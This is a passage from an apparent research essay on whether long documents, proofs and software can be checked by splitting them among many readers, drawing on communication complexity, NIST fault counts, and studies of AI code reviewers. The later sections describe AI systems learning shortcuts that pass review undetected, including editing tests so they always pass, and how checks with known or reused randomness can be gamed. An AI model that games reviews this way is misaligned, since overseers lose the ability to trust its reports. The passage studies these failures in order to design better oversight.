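Two other results bear on the general objection. On claims about a single short story, Claude 3 Opus did up to 44.5 percentage points worse when given the whole collection than when given only that story, which supports splitting a document where the boundaries are obvious. The models also averaged 56.4% on historical fiction but 38.8% on speculative fiction. This would fit with shared background knowledge helping, since it helps less with an invented world, although the speculative novels were also longer on average.

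### The worker who has left the room

The poisoned drink illustrates an objection to factored cognition that the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes raised in a discussion of Harth's sequence. Byrnes thinks of human understanding as millions of small routines that mostly do nothing, but respond when they recognise something. A programmer can rely on the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and Mac because other routines respond to exceptions, such as file paths. Similarly, someone may sit silently in a meeting until they hear a colleague suggest an idea that they themselves tried without success last week.

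A worker in factored cognition, by contrast, presents a report and leaves, so they can't mention something they know if it becomes relevant an hour later. Byrnes was therefore sceptical that people could get very far this way.

This is the index problem. The worker's knowledge is the table, and the later discussion determines which entry matters. A report that covers everything that might come up has to be very long, but a worker who stays for the discussion needs only a short exchange to answer the question that does come up.

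In the index problem, Bob knows which entry he wants, but in the meeting, the colleague with the bad idea doesn't know there is anything to ask, so the coordinator has to show everyone each draft. If a hundred readers of the safety report all check a thousand-word draft against their own pages, they read 100,000 extra words in total, a fifth of the report's length. Most of them have nothing to add, so the replies are short.

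That would be expensive with people, but with AI workers the coordinator can call the same model again, giving it the same pages and the new draft. Harth agreed with Byrnes that the constraint is a problem, but didn't think this made it unsolvable.

Harth's account of what counts as a subproblem also depends on message length. An hour of thinking about a chess position produces many impressions that nobody could summarise briefly, but "How good is this move?" is a proper subproblem because the answer may be just that the move is terrible.

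Byrnes's objection remains stronger when nobody knows which draft to circulate. Any paragraph in the report might remind some other reader of a conflict. To catch every such conflict, all hundred readers would have to read all 500,000 words, or 50 million words in total. This is the same task as the search for contradictions, and it still takes a lot of reading even if readers can ask questions.

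### Quality and originality

Much of what people mean by the quality of a long text is local. Clear sentences and sound paragraphs on one page are evidence that the next page has them too, so readers can grade a sample of pages and average the grades. Other qualities depend on links between distant parts, such as whether the ending follows from the beginning, or whether the argument in chapter 9 needs an assumption that chapter 3 rejected. The coordinator can circulate an outline and ask readers about those links, so judging the structure resembles Byrnes's meeting. Finding every flaw of this kind would again require comparing every part with every other part, but a judgment of overall quality rarely depends on a single flaw.

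For judging originality, the important cut is between the text and everything written before it. A text usually has only a few main ideas, so the coordinator can send them to many readers of the earlier literature and ask each reader whether they recognise one. This takes little communication, but recognising an idea can be very hard. In one of Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab's tests, models had to find mathematical analogues in a collection of about 278,000 tokens. A helper could compare each candidate with the query separately, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only between 13.5 and 20.0 out of 100 in the recursive setup, depending on its training. The model probably struggled to recognise resemblances behind different wording, a difficulty that communication bounds don't measure.

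The table applies the test to each task. "One-way" means that every reader sends one note and can't be asked anything afterwards.

| Task | What must cross the cut | Would an approximate answer do? | Do questions help? | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a passage | A short quotation | No need | Readers only need the original question | Easy to split | Experiments |
| Follow a chain of references | One clause per step | No | Yes, one per step | Easy with enough rounds, hard one-way | Theorems, and experiments on networks of links |
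| Count or average | A few totals per reader | Usually | Little | Easy to split | Experiments |
| List pairs by category | One category per entry | No need | Little | Easy to split, despite the number of pairs | Experiments |
| Summarise | Main points, and details that matter later | Yes | Yes, a second round | Mostly easy | Reasoning; experiments are mixed |
| Find any contradiction between distant passages | Every claim that might conflict | No | Only if readers can regroup the claims | Could inherit the hardness, in proportion to the number of claims | Reasoning from disjointness; experiments show difficulty but not its cause |
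| Check one claim about a whole book | Often one bit, sometimes an unnoticed detail | No | Yes | Mostly easy with questions, sometimes hard one-way | Reasoning from examples in NoCha |
| Judge overall quality | Local grades, and links between distant parts | Usually | Yes | Mostly easy with questions | Reasoning |
| Judge originality | The text's main ideas | Sometimes | Yes | Little communication, but matches are hard to recognise | Reasoning, and one related experiment |

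## Which tasks of checking software and long reasoning could inherit the hardness?

Many software faults are conflicts between parts that look fine separately, like the valve on page 40 and the procedure on page 812. Engineers have counted how many conditions must coincide before a program fails, so the number involved in a conflict is better known for software than for documents.

### How many settings trigger a failure?

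In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a large data system that NASA was developing. For each failure, they counted the conditions needed to trigger it. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

NIST, the US standards institute where Kuhn works, has collected similar counts for other systems. The table, from its *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2010), gives the percentage of failures that needed at most the stated number of settings.

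| Settings | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian security centre, adds several later systems and still reports no failure that needed more than six variables. One likely reason is that programs seldom base a decision on many variables. In the aircraft software NIST examined, 74% of 7,685 branching conditions used one variable and 94% used at most two, although one used 19.

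These counts cover only failures that somebody noticed and could explain. For the medical devices, 109 of 342 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions. NIST suggests that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the remaining faults may take more settings to trigger.

A fault that needs three particular settings is very different from parity. Once those three have the wrong values, the program fails whatever the other settings are. If different readers know different settings, each can report in one bit whether their part of the bad combination is present. But if a program with 20 on/off settings failed whenever an odd number of them were on, knowing 19 settings would never be enough to predict a failure. (A tester would still find that fault almost immediately, because half of all tests would trigger it.)

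A task can be hard to split even when all its interactions are small. Disjointness consists entirely of two-way interactions, since a valve causes a conflict if it is on both Alice's and Bob's lists. It is hard because there are many possible pairs, each divided between the parties. The NIST figures therefore make parity a poor model of software faults, but they don't rule out disjointness.

### Testing every small combination

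Testing avoids the problem because the computer that runs a test has all the settings at once. The remaining difficulty is the number of tests. Combinatorial testing reduces that number by covering every combination of values for any, say, three settings, rather than for all of them together.

Ten on/off settings allow 1,024 possible tests. There are 120 ways to choose three of the settings, and each group of three can take eight patterns, so there are 960 patterns to cover. Each test covers 120 of them, so at least eight tests are needed. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in an article also called *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give a set of 13 tests that covers all 960 patterns.

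Random tests show why the number stays manageable for larger systems. Suppose there are n settings with v values each, and the tester wants to cover every combination of t settings. A random test contains a given combination with probability 1/v^t, so after N random tests,

P(some combination is missing) ≤ C(n, t) × v^t × (1 − 1/v^t)^N,

where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t settings out of n. For fixed t and v, this becomes small once N is on the order of log n. Carefully chosen tests do better than random ones by a constant factor. For ten settings with four values each, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker needed 151 tests to cover all three-way combinations, compared with about 914 random ones.

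In their larger example, 20 settings with five values each allow about 95 trillion tests. Covering all three-way combinations takes 444 tests, and covering all four-way combinations takes 3,019. With 30 settings, the four-way number rises only to 3,749. Larger combinations require many more tests, because covering all combinations of t settings with v values each takes at least v^t tests. With ten values per setting, covering all six-way combinations takes at least a million.

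Someone also has to know what the program should do in each test. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker describe a trial that used 41 deliberately faulty versions of a module from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Testing pairs of input values caught 53% of the faults, and testing up to five-way combinations caught all of them. But the team first had to write a formal model of the module to supply the right answers, which took time and expertise.

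The number of settings that trigger a failure can also differ from the number of facts a reader would have to compare to find it. The software failure that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket needed only one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than its predecessor, Ariane 4, had reached. A test at the new velocity would have triggered it. As with the valve and the procedure, someone reading the code would have had to compare two facts, the largest number that one conversion could handle and the flight path of the new rocket.

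### How far does a change spread?

Another way to measure how many parts belong together is to trace which files in a program depend on each other. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, did this for 1,286 releases of 17 applications, counting indirect dependencies as well as direct ones. In most releases they found a single large core, a group of files that all depend on each other directly or indirectly. The core contained 9% of the files in the median release, with a range of 1% to 75%.

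In an early version of the Mozilla web browser, 561 of the 1,684 files were in the core, and another 448 depended on them. A change to any core file could therefore have affected about a thousand files, or 60% of the program.

Mozilla's developers then reorganised the code to make it more modular. In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006) found that the browser was less modular than the Linux operating system before the redesign and more modular than Linux afterwards. In the last Mozilla release that Baldwin and colleagues examined, the core held 157 of 5,899 files, under 3%. So the amount of local structure in a program depends partly on whether somebody worked to create it.

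The organisation that writes the code may matter too. In five pairs of programs with similar size and purpose, the open-source program always had a smaller core than the one that started as a commercial product. For financial software, the core made up 3.4% of the open-source program and 69.6% of the other. Baldwin and colleagues think that developers who work far apart have to write parts that depend less on each other, though their sample wasn't random. They also found that core files are often scattered across a program's modules, in which case giving each reader one module would split the core among several readers.

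A map of dependencies gives only a rough idea of what readers would need to exchange. A file that calls a function in another file usually relies on a few facts about that function, not on all its code. Effects can also spread without any such link, as when two programs read and write the same kind of data file without calling each other. *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) cites findings that many effects of a change don't follow structural links, and that identifying the affected code often takes more effort than making the change.

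*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) tested whether an AI agent's change causes more trouble later when many files or functions depend on it. The number of dependent files or functions had no measurable association with how well the next task went or how much effort it took. It helped if the earlier change had reached the code that the next task needed.

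### Sorting the tasks

The four-part test for documents also works for software and reasoning. The table assumes that different readers hold different parts and that no reader has all of them.

| Task | What readers must exchange | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reconcile totals | One subtotal each | Easy to split |
| Compare copies | A short random fingerprint | Easy to split |
| Check a formal proof | Statements of the results that each part uses | Easy once someone has written out every step |
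| Check that assumptions don't contradict each other | Every assumption that might conflict | Could inherit the hardness |
| Check that components fit together | Specifications | Easy if the specifications are short and complete, impossible from verdicts alone |
| Find timing faults | When and how each process uses what they share | Easy if all processes follow a common rule, otherwise could inherit the hardness |
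| Find out what a whole system leaks | Everything that each part reveals | Could inherit the hardness |

Matching totals don't prove that the entries match, because errors can cancel out. Comparing fingerprints of the entries would detect such errors.

### Proofs and arguments

In a formal proof, every step follows by a fixed rule from earlier steps that it names. Suppose a hundred readers split up a proof of a thousand lemmas (intermediate results). Each reader gets ten lemmas with their proofs, plus the statements of any other lemmas those proofs use. The reader checks the ten proofs, confirms that they use only earlier lemmas, and sends one bit. If every bit is "yes" and all the readers had the same statements, the whole proof is right. The readers can use fingerprints to confirm that their statements match.

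This property also lets a judge settle a debate by cross-examination after reading a single step, but someone must first write out the steps and collect the statements. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI models prove that programs are correct, puts everything a proof needs from other files into one file, because working with a whole large project could take far more resources. The paper also notes that a verifier can confirm that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what the user wanted.

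An ordinary argument can also fail because its assumptions contradict each other, even if every step is valid. Suppose one half of an investigator's argument assumes that certain people were in London on a given night, and the other half assumes that certain people were in Paris that night. The assumptions contradict each other exactly when somebody is on both lists. If the lists are long and each is held by a different reader, checking for a contradiction is the disjointness problem.

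Readers can avoid the problem by sorting the claims by person. But a long argument may never state its assumptions in a form that can be sorted this way. For example, a reader would need to know when the train left to tell whether "the witness saw him at dinner" conflicts with "he took the evening train".

### Components and their specifications

Two teams building parts that must work together normally agree on a specification of what each part may assume about the other. Each team then checks its own part against the specification and reports one bit. If they report only verdicts without an agreed specification, the coordinator learns nothing about whether the parts fit, as with the connector order, where each agent could only report a 50% chance.

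*AutoSOUP* (2026), which automates formal checks of single components for memory errors, warns that a component can pass because the check made unjustified assumptions about its surroundings. The coordinator therefore needs those assumptions as well as the result, and somebody has to check them against the other components.

*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) tested this kind of division with language models. A model described each piece of a program in ordinary language, and the analysis of other pieces used those descriptions. The test programs included 897 with memory faults and 814 without. The table compares this method with one that doesn't divide the analysis.

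| Model | False alarms, undivided | False alarms, divided | Missed faults, undivided | Missed faults, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 307 | 183 | 4 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 63 | 137 | 44 | 31 |

Only the strongest model improved without getting worse elsewhere. According to the paper, if a description leaves out a condition, dividing the analysis can amplify the error. The results show that written summaries can carry enough information for some faults, but the test programs are too small to show how long the summaries would have to be for a large system.

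### Timing faults

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warn that combinatorial testing may work less well for software that depends on the order of events. They give the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft as an example of a failure with a complicated cause, in which a long series of events blocked critical processes. The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of steps. Two processes can interleave in 184,756 ways if each has ten steps, and in about 9 × 10^58 ways if each has a hundred.

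Finding a clash between two processes is mostly a problem of computation, since one computer can usually have the code of both. It becomes a communication problem if two readers each have the code of only one process. If both processes run on fixed timetables and use a shared device in certain time slots, finding a clash is the same problem as finding a meeting time from two people's diaries. Without fixed timetables, the readers would have to consider every order in which the steps might happen.

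Engineers usually prevent such clashes with a rule that can be checked in each process separately. For example, the rule might require every process to lock the device before using it and release it afterwards. Each reader can then report in one bit whether a process follows the rule, without comparing timetables. But the rule has to cover everything the processes share, and a reader who sees only one process may not know what that includes.

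Writing down such rules precisely has been hard for AI models. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models added formal specifications to functions so that a verification program could check them. The models succeeded on about 51% of the simplest functions but only about 12% of those in which several processes run at once. They did equally badly on functions with loops, so timing isn't the only difficulty. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, are well behind current ones.

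### What a whole system leaks

Two components' logs can together reveal a secret that neither reveals alone. Suppose a system masks a one-bit secret s with random bits r₁, …, rₙ. One component logs the XOR of s and rᵢ for every i on a list A, and the other logs rᵢ for every i on a list B. Each log alone looks like a sequence of random bits. If some i is on both lists, anyone with both logs can work out s. Otherwise, the logs reveal nothing about it.

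Deciding whether the system leaks is therefore the disjointness problem, which is hard when the lists are long and related. An approximate answer isn't enough, because a single shared mask reveals the secret.

Some questions about leaks are easier. If the components reveal plain records and an overseer wants to know roughly how many different customers are affected, the readers can use the method for counting different valves. A designer can also give each component its own range of masks, so that each reader only has to check that a component stayed within its range.

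### What AI code reviewers miss

Code review provides the most direct evidence on whether real faults become harder to find as they spread over more files. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that human reviewers easily spot local errors but struggle to predict side effects in distant modules. AI reviewers show a similar pattern. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), eight AI agents together found 69.6% of the security flaws whose cause lay in one file, but 38.5% of those whose cause involved five or more files.

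Part of that gap comes from the size of the changes. Among changes to six or more files, the figures were 59.0% and 38.6%. The comparison is also observational, so flaws that involve many files may be harder to find for other reasons. More importantly, in nearly all these tasks the change under review included the relevant files, so each agent could see them all. A lack of communication therefore can't explain the misses.

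*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high if it was directly visible in the change. Catching the others required knowing the project, comparing the change with other files or running the program. Only the comparison with other files resembles finding the conflict between pages 40 and 812, and the 2.6 figure doesn't separate bugs that need it from the other two kinds.

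The best-documented benchmark largely leaves such faults out. For *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) started with 2,294 known bugs in open-source Python projects. They discarded bugs that a model judged impossible to infer from the code change, and those they couldn't trace to exactly one earlier change. This left 584, and they tested AI reviewers on 174 of them. Even after this selection, the best reviewers found only about a third. The selection makes the benchmark fairer to reviewers, but it excludes any bug created by two separate changes that are each harmless alone.

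One gap in the reviewers' knowledge does resemble a real cut. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI reviewers on instruction files for coding agents working in a project. Even with access to the whole project, they raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the valid concerns that human reviewers had raised. The paper suggests that the AI reviewers missed what developers know but haven't written down. No AI system can read that knowledge, however long its context. Asking the developers would help, although a reviewer may not know what to ask, as in Byrnes's meeting.

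### The strongest candidates

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that an AI agent can have the code, tests, history and documentation in its context at once. Where that is true, communication bounds don't apply. The strongest candidates for inheriting the hardness are therefore tasks whose parts are kept separate, for example by secrecy between companies or because the system is too large for any one reader.

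Detecting leaks across several components is the strongest candidate for inheriting the hardness. The people responsible for each log may not be allowed to share it, the pieces can be perfectly complementary, and a single overlap is enough for a leak. The next strongest is checking components from suppliers who won't show each other their code, provided that many details could conflict and no short specification covers them. Detecting timing faults is a weaker candidate, because one computer can often examine all the processes, and the main difficulty is then the number of possible orders.

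The case for all three rests mainly on reductions from disjointness. The NIST counts show how many conditions trigger a failure, and dependency maps show which files are connected, but neither measures how many bits readers would have to exchange to find the fault. The code review studies don't measure this either, because they didn't divide the same program among reviewers in different ways. A useful experiment would give one reader a whole faulty program and split the same program among the members of each team. It would vary the number of details that could conflict and test whether the length of the messages the teams need grows in proportion, even when they have a good protocol and can ask each other questions.

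## Does it matter who chooses the cases to be checked?

Hard inputs seldom arise by accident. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, imagines a world where hard problems exist but are too hard to find. In that world, a schoolteacher who wants to humiliate the young Gauss might need a week to find a problem that Gauss can't solve in a day. Impagliazzo presumes that "real life" isn't adversarial enough to produce such problems, so people there could mostly act as if hard problems didn't exist.

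The blog Computational Complexity (2024) observes that people can now solve the NP problems (roughly, problems whose solutions are easy to check) that come up in practice, yet cryptography remains unbroken. A delivery routing problem comes from the layout of a town, whereas people design cryptographic codes to be hard to break.

This protects an overseer only when the cases arise independently of the review. If an AI system learns from the review, training makes whatever passed more common. Suppose 1% of its safety reports take a shortcut that the review never detects, and that these reports are 5% more likely to pass than sound ones, perhaps because they leave fewer awkward details to explain. If each kind of report spreads in proportion to its pass rate, the odds of a shortcut grow by a factor of 1.05 per round. After 100 rounds, the odds are 131 times as high, and 57% of reports take the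 shortcut.

This arithmetic holds even if the system doesn't want to deceive anyone, but it assumes that the shortcut brings an advantage. A fault that the review misses but that brings no advantage would stay at about 1%. Shortcuts often do bring one. Li and colleagues note that even in slightly misconfigured training environments for programming, AI systems often find cheating solutions, such as editing the tests so that they always pass.

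Yao's minimax principle assumes an opponent who picks inputs to defeat the protocol, and training can push a system some way toward that role. A theorem about computation shows how little an opponent may need. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case*, consider programs that try to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Given the code of any efficient program that sometimes gets this wrong, they can quickly produce at most three formulas, at least one of which it gets wrong. (The method works for infinitely many formula lengths, though not necessarily for every length.)

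One can find the program's mistakes by running it on a formula that states "this program fails on some formula of length n." If the program rejects the formula, it has made a mistake, because the statement is true. If it accepts, the next step is to fix the variables one at a time, running the program again after each. If the program accepts a formula but rejects both ways of fixing the next variable, one of those three answers must be wrong. Otherwise, the search ends at a formula on which the program fails, and repeating the procedure on that formula exposes a mistake.

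The theorem doesn't cover communication, and it relies on having the checker's source code, which nobody has for a human reviewer. But it undermines the general idea that hard cases must be hard to find. Cases that are hard to find for someone who knows nothing about the checker may be easy to find for someone who knows how it works.

### Pieces that reveal nothing

A fault spread over several parts of a document does not necessarily leave a trace in each part. Shamir (1979) proved in *How to Share a Secret* that, for any numbers k and n with k at most n, one can divide data into n pieces so that any k of them determine the data, while k − 1 or fewer reveal nothing about it.

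The smallest example has two pieces and works like the masked secret in the two components' logs. One piece is a fair coin flip r, and the other is r XOR s, where s is the secret bit. Neither piece alone reveals anything about s, but XORing them gives s.

For larger groups, Shamir uses a random polynomial q of degree at most k − 1, with the secret as its value at zero:

q(x) = secret + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁x^(k−1), modulo a prime.

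The pieces are q(1), q(2), …, q(n). Any k points determine the polynomial and therefore the secret. With only k − 1 points, every possible secret is consistent with exactly one polynomial through them, and all these polynomials are equally likely, so the points give no information about the secret.

The construction, which uses polynomials, is also compact, since no piece needs to be longer than the secret. Shamir starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. Solving it with ordinary locks takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

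This is an existence theorem, and it holds however clever the readers are. It disproves the assumption that enough careful reading of separate parts must eventually turn up a hint. It doesn't show how often real work contains such a division. It also isn't a communication lower bound, because people who know which pieces belong together can exchange them, which takes little communication when the secret is short.

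### What selection can reach

One serious reply to the worry about worst cases is that selection finds what is easy to reach. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a survey, describes Leslie Valiant's model of evolution, in which selection depends only on how well each variant performs overall. The rules that can evolve in this model are exactly those a learner could find from correlations between its guesses and the right answers. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) recounts Valiant's proof that rules of the form "all of these must be present" can evolve when inputs are uniformly random, and that parities cannot.

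The difficulty depends on how many parts must be in place at once. According to *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), learning the parity of an unknown set of k bits out of n with the usual training method takes at least on the order of n^k samples. When n = 1,000, that is about a million samples for k = 2 and 10^30 for k = 10. If a shortcut helps only when ten separate details are all in place, the first nine bring no reward, so selection cannot favor partial progress.

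However, rewards for intermediate steps can remove the obstacle. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of large parity that gradient training fails to learn from final answers alone. When training also supplies the parities of pairs, then of pairs of pairs, and so on, a simplified transformer learns the whole parity from a manageable number of samples. For 1,024 secret bits, this takes ten stages. A review process that gives detailed partial credit might accidentally reward intermediate steps in a similar way, though learning a parity is only a loose analogy for learning to pass review.

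The reply therefore works best against elaborate constructions. Blind selection can easily produce a conflict between two pages, since it has only two parts, and that conflict is enough to defeat readers who each see ten pages. A system that can reason about how its work will be reviewed also isn't limited to blind selection.

Optimisation can also lead to unusual cases, even with no reviewer involved. Impagliazzo gives the example of designing the smallest circuit for a job. A checking method might work on nearly all circuits and still fail on the smallest ones, because they are so untypical. The method's track record therefore doesn't cover the circuits an engineer is looking for when optimising hard enough.

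### Keeping the checks unpredictable

The overseer also chooses when to draw the random checks. The 20-bit fingerprint for comparing files is reliable only if whoever chose the files didn't know the coins. Someone who knows them can take any 21 positions in a file and, by linear algebra, find a group of them whose bits can be flipped without changing any of the 20 parities.

*Sketching in Adversarial Environments* (Mironov, Naor and Segev, 2008) analyses the case where an adversary who knows all of two parties' shared randomness chooses their data, and each party must compress its data into a summary before they communicate. One of its examples is plagiarism detection, where the suspected plagiarist chose the documents. To compare sets of up to K items from a universe of N, the summaries need at least on the order of √(K log(N/K)) bits. For a million items out of a billion, that is about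 3,000 bits, ignoring constants. A few dozen bits would be enough if the adversary had to choose the data without knowing the randomness.

An adversary with limited computing power is less of a problem. In *Low Communication Complexity Protocols, Collision Resistant Hash Functions and Secret Key-Agreement Protocols*, Cohen and Naor (2022) study lower bounds when nobody can feasibly find the bad inputs. They show that the parties can beat the usual bounds for private coins by using a cryptographic hash function, for which nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. But if the adversary has seen the public coins, a fixed number of bits is never enough, even when the adversary's computing power is limited. If the parties can agree on a secret key first, c bits again reduce the error for comparing files to about 2^(−c), as when the adversary hasn't seen the coins.

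Using fresh random coins for every review takes even fewer resources. Reusing old coins is risky because a check's responses leak information about its random choices. *Unmasking Vulnerabilities* (2024) points out that optimisation processes can then produce inputs that depend on those choices, even if nobody intends it. The check also needs enough coins. *Shared Randomness in Locally Checkable Problems* (2025), which studies networks of computers that each see only their surroundings, finds that a public random string loses its "surprise element" if it is too short.

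The overseer can also randomise which pages each reader gets. If a hundred readers each get ten random pages after the system has submitted its report, two conflicting pages go to the same reader 0.9% of the time. This only reduces the shortcut's advantage from 5% to about 4%. But the advantage disappears if training also penalises the system by 4.5 times the reward for a pass whenever a reader catches the shortcut. This assumes that a reader who has both pages will notice the conflict.

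Surprise makes the cheap protocols safe to use again. It doesn't help with disjointness or inner product, which stay hard even with shared coins.

### The price of a stricter format

For those problems, the overseer can change the work by restricting what it accepts. One rule is to accept only modular work, in which a short specification states everything one part may assume about another. A second is to reject any argument that fails if a single premise is false. Li and colleagues build the second rule into their protocol by capping an argument's fractional block sensitivity at ρ.

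Some honest work breaks these rules. In the example of the 99 published papers, Alice would lose with a bare majority of 50 even if she were right. The table shows how the choice of ρ affects such claims. The third column treats all majorities from 50 to 99 as equally common. The last column gives the average number of debates needed to catch a false claim that goes through three rounds.

| Limit ρ | True majorities refused | Share of true majorities refused | Debates to catch a false claim |
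|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 to 65 papers | 32% | Up to 64 |
| 10 | 50 to 54 papers | 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| 50 | None | 0% | Up to 125,000 |

Long proofs are a harder case, because every step is necessary. Splitting a 1,000-step proof into parts over several rounds can meet a limit of ten, but as with parity, the judge might then as well read the whole proof. This matters little if a computer can check the steps, but it is a problem for long arguments in which every step needs human judgment.

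Chen and colleagues, for example, describe training a language model to write long, high-stakes contracts, where a correct training label requires every passage to be right. Reading an entire contract for one label is too expensive, but lawyers already read a contract once before a client signs it. Applying the rule therefore costs much more during training, when the system produces thousands of contracts, than it does for the few that people use.

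The rule about modules would exclude tightly optimised code, which is often fast because it ignores the boundaries between modules. One part may rely on the exact order in which another stores its data, or two parts may share a calculation that a clean design would do twice. If keeping the parts separate makes a program 10% slower, nobody would notice in a script that runs once a night. But a $100 million computing job would cost another $10 million, and its owner may prefer to pay for one reader who can examine all the code together.

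Writing specifications also takes work. If the AI system writes them, selection will favour specifications that omit whatever causes trouble in review. Someone else has to write them, or at least check that they are complete, and that person needs to understand how the parts interact.

The rule still applies when the plant has built-in redundancy. If each of 10,000 points had two valves, a single point with both valves bad would still make the claim that the plant is safe false.

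### Who has to prove it?

In ordinary quality control, anyone who thinks a sample is misleading has to give a reason. A factory that weighs every hundredth packet of biscuits assumes that faults have causes, such as worn machinery, that don't depend on which packets the inspector picks. A wrong verdict leads to a refund or a recall, so it is reasonable to wait for evidence before doubting the sample.

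High-stakes assurance usually reverses this. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it, and the regulator doesn't have to prove it harmful. Computer security is stricter still. Impagliazzo advises always assuming that attackers will spend far more effort on a system than its legitimate users routinely do.

The objection that real tasks aren't worst cases applies well to the biscuit factory. It would also apply to low-stakes AI work, such as sorting customer emails, where people can notice and correct mistakes. But when a system trained to pass review writes a safety report, the developer should have to show that split review works, since the developer chose both the training and the review.

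A developer could show this by planting conflicts between distant pages and counting how many the readers miss. If they catch all of 300 independently planted conflicts, the miss rate for conflicts of that kind is below 1% with 95% confidence. The result may not carry over to other kinds. Similarly, Gutfreund and colleagues conclude that, for their formulas, a method that works well on one source of inputs will fail on some other source that an efficient process can generate, unless the whole problem is easy. Further training changes the source, so the developer would have to repeat the test after each round, with conflicts modelled on what the system now produces.
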